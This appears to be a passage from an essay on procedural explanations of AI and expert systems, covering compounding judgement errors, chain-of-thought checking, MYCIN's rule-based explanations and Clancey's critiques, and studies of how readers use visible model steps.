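An explanation of the sentencing calculation covers everything except how the judgements were made. It shows that the fraud received 2 points for sophisticated means and how those points changed the total, but not how anyone decided that the means were sophisticated. A judgement step fails the first of the four conditions for a procedural explanation, but if the judgements are treated as part of the input, the rest of the calculation meets all four.

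Wrong judgements also accumulate. Suppose a procedure has five judgement steps, each of them right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

About two in five explanations would therefore contain at least one wrong judgement. For all five judgements to be right 90% of the time, each judgement would have to be right about 97.9% of the time. Longer procedures are more likely to contain an error. The medical cases have about 13 codes each, and 13 independent decisions, each 90% likely to be right, would all be right only about a quarter of the time.

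Errors are not independent when one mistake affects several steps. A model that takes a patient's old medical history for a list of current illnesses will probably misjudge many of the codes at once. At one extreme, all five steps go wrong on the same 10% of inputs and are all right on the other 90%. At the other, no two errors fall on the same input, so errors affect 5 × 10% = 50% of inputs and all five steps are right only half the time. If we know only that each step is right 90% of the time, we can conclude only that all five are right on between 50% and 90% of inputs.

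Steps can also depend on one another because each uses the result of the last. The chance that they are all right then depends on how often each step is right when all the earlier ones were right. If that figure is 90% for each of the five steps, all five will be right 59% of the time, whether or not the errors are independent.

A wrong judgement does not always lead to a wrong answer. If a refund has five conditions and a customer fails two of them, a clerk who misses one failure will still refuse the refund. An error is more likely to affect the result in the sentencing calculation, where wrongly adding or omitting points usually changes the total.

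### Finding the error or moving the hard part

One argument for these explanations is that they show where something went wrong. Cohen and Cohen examined the traces that led to wrong answers in their 23 tasks. In 77.8% of these traces, they found a step that had returned a wrong result, such as "sport_for" returning "rugby" for Cazorla. In the other 22.2%, each step looked right on its own, but the model had used the wrong sequence of steps or copied a value incorrectly.

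*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of search. It translates a chain of thought into typed steps. Ordinary code recalculates every computation and checks that no step relies on a later one. For a deduction in ordinary language, a second language model receives only the premises, the stated rule and the conclusion, and judges whether the conclusion follows. The system then reports any faulty step to the model that wrote the chain of thought so that it can correct its reasoning.

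This raised the success rate of a version of Qwen3 trained for reasoning from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot planning problems. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. These checks show that a chain is sound, but they don't show that the model reached its answer by following it.

Critics can reply that such systems only move the hard part into a step with a simple name. *VeryTrace* also offers some support for this view. On the family puzzles in CLUTRR, which contain nothing to calculate, it raised the same model's accuracy from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a simpler method where the model writes questions to check its own answer reached 70.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that their system could use its mechanical checks less often on these puzzles. *VeryTrace* did better than the simpler method with two weaker models, but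 the stronger Qwen3 model checked those models' reasoning, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

Locating an error also requires someone who can recognise it. Cohen and Cohen could tell that "rugby" was wrong because they could find out which sport Cazorla plays. Knowing that a result depended on whether a fraud was sophisticated is much less useful to a reader who cannot judge that, although the reader could ask a lawyer about that one point instead of the whole case.

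The critics' objection is strongest when the judgement step is nearly as large as the original task. The question about Aristotle breaks down into two facts that anyone can look up. The sentencing case breaks down into several narrow questions that lawyers can argue about separately, guided by earlier cases. Cohen and Cohen's sarcasm task is to choose the sarcastic sentence from a pair, and its steps include summarising each sentence, judging it and deciding whether it is sarcastic. If the last step returns "true" for the wrong sentence, a reader learns little more from that step than from the wrong answer itself.

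## Whether following the steps amounts to understanding

A procedure can puzzle its reader even when none of its steps requires judgement. Pupils learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, so 3/4 ÷ 1/2 becomes 3/4 × 2, which is 3/2. They can do this correctly for years without knowing why it works. *Discriminant validity and interrelations of conceptual and procedural knowledge* describes how researchers in mathematics education distinguish procedural from conceptual knowledge. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of the rules and algorithms for solving problems. Conceptual knowledge enables a student to explain why a procedure works, judge whether an answer is reasonable, and apply an idea to unfamiliar problems.

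Keil made a similar point in 2006 about cash machines. In the sentence that Tan quotes, Keil observes that people can know how to operate one without having any understanding of how it works. This suggests an objection to procedural explanations:

1. An explanation succeeds only if it helps someone understand.
2. To understand why something is so, a person has to know what makes it so, such as a cause or a general principle.
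3. A person can carry out every step of a procedure and get the right result without knowing this.
4. A procedural explanation can therefore be complete and faithful and still fail to explain.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) accepts the first premise, treating understanding as the goal of a successful explanation. The cash machine example supports the third premise less than it seems to, because the customer's steps are different from the machine's. The customer inserts a card, enters a number and chooses an amount. If the machine refuses to pay out, a procedural explanation would be that the customer asked for $50, the balance is $40, and the machine refuses any request above the balance. A customer who reads this knows why the machine refused. Dividing fractions is a better example for the objection, because the pupil carries out the steps that produce the answer.

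People also seem to judge their knowledge of procedures more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, the participants rated their understanding lower. They overestimated their knowledge less when asked about a procedure, such as how to cook pasta. A reader who is rightly confident that they can apply a procedure may therefore be wrong to feel equally confident that they understand why it works.

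### Which kind of cause a procedure gives

Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, reviews psychological research on explanation and starts from Aristotle's four "causes", or ways of answering a why-question. The efficient cause is what brought something about, as when lightning starts a forest fire. The final cause is a purpose, as when we say that pens have ink because they are for writing. The material cause is what a thing is made of. The formal cause is the kind of thing it is, or the properties that make it that kind of thing.

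Lombrozo describes Prasada and Dillingham's experiments on formal causes, in which people found it natural to say that something is crunchy because it is a carrot, but not that something has a radio because it is a car. They thought crunchiness was as common among carrots as radios were among cars, so statistics don't explain the difference.

Tan relates procedures to formal cause because their steps refer to properties of the input, and adds that a formal cause works like a definition and does not convey a mechanism. Tan also writes that psychologists do not consider a procedure to be an explanation. But Lombrozo treats formal cause as one of the ways people explain things, so relating procedures to it is a reason to count them as explanations.

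How a step is classified also depends on what is being explained. When a program runs the marriage rule, finding the words "and his wife" between the names Tom Brady and Gisele Bündchen causes the output "married", just as lightning causes a fire. The step is therefore an efficient cause of the output, but it did not cause the couple's marriage, which came about through their wedding.

### Two questions with different answers

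Given this difference, the best reply to the objection is that a faithful procedure explains why the system produced its output, because those steps produced it. The objection is that the procedure doesn't explain why the output is true, which is a separate question.

People may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its results are consistent with a legal or moral code. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes this as one of four problems that Ed Felten, a computer scientist, identified with explaining algorithms. For example, a 19-year-old man may understand how a rule list classifies him as likely to reoffend and still want to know how that classification is consistent with such a code.

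*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests a rough way to measure how deeply people understand something, by how many questions they can answer about what would have happened if things had been different, and how varied those questions are. Someone with the film-review classifier's two word lists understands the classifier deeply, because they can predict its output for any change in the wording. They can't use the lists to work out whether the reviewer would have enjoyed a shorter film.

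The reply works less well for some procedures than for others. *Technological Understanding* proposes that a device is intelligible to people if they can recognise the typical consequences of its operations without performing them. The short rule list for predicting new criminal charges meets this standard, because one can see at a glance that nobody over 22 with three or fewer prior offences gets a "yes". The rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues found inside a small network is harder to understand in this way. A patient reader with a calculator could carry out all the steps for 100 and 50 and arrive at 37. That reader would have a complete explanation of why the network output 37, but might never notice that the network adds, which is the most useful thing to know about it.

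### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Rule-based expert systems provide a good test of the reply, because their designers could display the steps exactly. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding programming errors. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule the program was using. The team then realised that an English version would help doctors see why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, developed this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

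Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule that needs this information. Typing WHY again produces the rule that needs the first rule's conclusion, and so on up to the goal of identifying the organism. When the doctor finally answers "no", the program reasons as follows:

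1. A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed (rule 343).
2. A patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids (rule 395).
3. Rule 543 gives evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria, but only if the patient is receiving corticosteroids, so it does not apply.

After the consultation, the doctor can ask how MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received steroids, and the program cites rule 395. The answer is faithful because MYCIN used that rule. It would be an absurd answer to why the patient was not taking steroids, which presumably depends on what a doctor prescribed.

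Davis recognised that MYCIN could interpret the WHY command in only one way, as a request to identify which rule contains the current goal and what that rule reaches a conclusion about.

### What Clancey found missing

Clancey discovered how much this left out when he built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule and display it, but it contained nothing about bones or teeth.

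This gap is consistent with the reply, because the missing facts explain why the rule is right but played no part in MYCIN's reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that the gap is particularly severe in teaching, because students do not already know most of the rules and need more than a reminder.

Other gaps are harder to set aside:

- **The order of the questions.** MYCIN could not explain why it tried to establish that the infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. The author of a rule chose the order of its conditions, often for a good reason, but did not record the reason. The order in which MYCIN tried different rules had no medical reason behind it. It depended on when someone had entered them.
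- **Conditions with a hidden purpose.** Some rules applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there because the authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, so the program need not ask. A reader could easily conclude that alcoholism has a different medical effect at 18.
- **Numbers with a mixed meaning.** Rule 543 attaches 0.4 to *E. coli*. Clancey found that such numbers generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. A reader could repeat the calculation without knowing what 0.4 stood for.

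The last gap is a fault in the procedure itself. A person has to understand what the steps work on, and the steps fail this condition if nobody can say what a number measures. MYCIN's answers were faithful, but parts of them were harder to understand than their plain English made them seem.

Clancey and his colleagues also found that when they asked doctors for the missing reasons behind rules the doctors believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't give them, or did so slowly and tentatively. Satisfying reasons can also be false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still helps students remember the rule.

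Explanations of a rule also have no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to the drug's effect on bone, then to the molecules involved, and soon to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already know, such as that nobody wants black teeth. A written procedure ends with the prediction, but how far to explain its rules depends on the reader.

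### Adding the reasons

Clancey wrote a program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as stages in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and are more susceptible to infection. Clancey thought MYCIN would not work better if it reasoned in these terms, because doctors cannot observe most stages of an infection directly, and a student who always reasons from the underlying causes is slow at solving ordinary cases. The facts that justify a rule may therefore be poor steps for reaching a diagnosis.

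In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues regarded the reasons for a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he instead describes them as post-hoc "design rationales". They help people later to interpret why someone wrote the rule and to improve it, but they do not prove that it is correct.

Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) tied the reasons more closely to the program. Swartout supplied medical facts and general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer used them to write a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in too high a dose. XPLAIN recorded how each part of that program came from the facts and principles. When a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's blood calcium level, XPLAIN could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a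 dangerous rhythm, so the dose should be lower if calcium is high.

This explanation describes a second process, the writing of the program, and can be faithful to it because the automatic programmer used those facts. It is no more reliable than the facts. If Swartout had supplied a false fact, XPLAIN would have accurately explained why the program contained a bad rule.

### Departing from the steps

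In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Wick and Thompson argued that finding an answer and explaining it are separate problems, and that the steps that lead to an answer are often a poor way to present it. Human experts reorganise their reasoning when they explain a conclusion. Wick and Thompson's system, Rex, therefore used a separate body of knowledge to construct a new argument for the expert system's conclusion. This argument could differ a great deal from the steps the expert system had taken.

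Such an argument may answer "Why is this true?" better than a list of rules does. But it misdescribes the system wherever it departs from the steps the system took. A doctor reading it could not tell whether the system had reached a sound conclusion by a bad rule, and so would have no warning that the rule might fail on the next patient.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A programmer looking for a faulty rule needs the steps that actually ran, while a student needs the medical reasons. Persuasion is riskier, because an argument can convince people of a conclusion that the system reached badly. A survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a program of this kind, but it does not establish whether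 they should get the steps or the medical reasons.

### What readers do with visible steps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether people who have a model's exact steps can predict its output and notice its mistakes, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. The model used either two or eight features. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the features and the predicted price.

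Participants who saw a model with two features and visible weights were better at working out what it would predict, so in that sense the steps did what a procedural explanation should do. But seeing the steps did not make people follow the model's predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as the model greatly overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the visible weights gave people too much to take in.

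The result supports the distinction between the two questions. A person can work out the model's price from the weights alone, but noticing that the price is too high takes some knowledge of apartments and enough spare attention to use it. The result also shows that answering the first question can make the second one harder, a point that is missing from the reply to the objection.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which steps in a language model's written reasoning had influenced a later step. The researchers established the correct answers by changing the text and measuring the effect on the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where many of them agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

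These people could follow each sentence but could not see how the model had used it. The finding does not directly apply to a program that an interpreter runs, because each line of a program shows which earlier results it uses. But it does suggest that a text's resemblance to a procedure will not help readers tell which steps mattered.

Lombrozo reviews evidence that people learn more from study materials when they explain them to themselves. In one experiment, third- and fifth-grade pupils practised problems such as 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __. Those who were asked to explain the material were more likely to succeed later on problems involving subtraction. The most useful explanations related the material to general principles. A list of steps can be material for this kind of learning, but readers may have to find for themselves the principle that connects the steps.

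### Exact steps as training material

Language models also learn from worked steps, but a complete record of the steps can be worse than none. In *REASONING CORE*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) trained small language models on problems that a computer had generated and solved. For some tasks, they compared training on the answer alone with training on an exact record of the steps the algorithm took to find it.

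One task was to find the shortest route through a network. Suppose the road from A to B is 4 km, from A to C is 1 km, and from C to B is 2 km. The bare answer is "A, C, B". Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for this task, first records that B is 4 km away and C is 1 km away. It then moves to C, the nearer place, and replaces the 4 with a 3 because B is only 3 km away through C. The longer training text contained all these updates. Another task was to work out the grammatical structure of a string of symbols, and its longer training text gave the steps of a standard parsing algorithm in order.

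The records were correct, but models trained on them consistently did worse than models trained on the answers, even when both kinds of training had the same budget. Shortening the records did not reverse this result. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit more from learning how a route takes shape as a whole than from reproducing the algorithm's bookkeeping. They do not conclude that training on written reasoning is harmful in general.

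They measured how much probability the trained models gave to correct answers on a separate set of language tasks, and to ordinary text from the web. This shows which training text helped the models with other material, but not which text best explains a route. The record is still the right explanation of why Dijkstra's algorithm returned "A, C, B", because the algorithm chose that route when it replaced the 4 with a 3.
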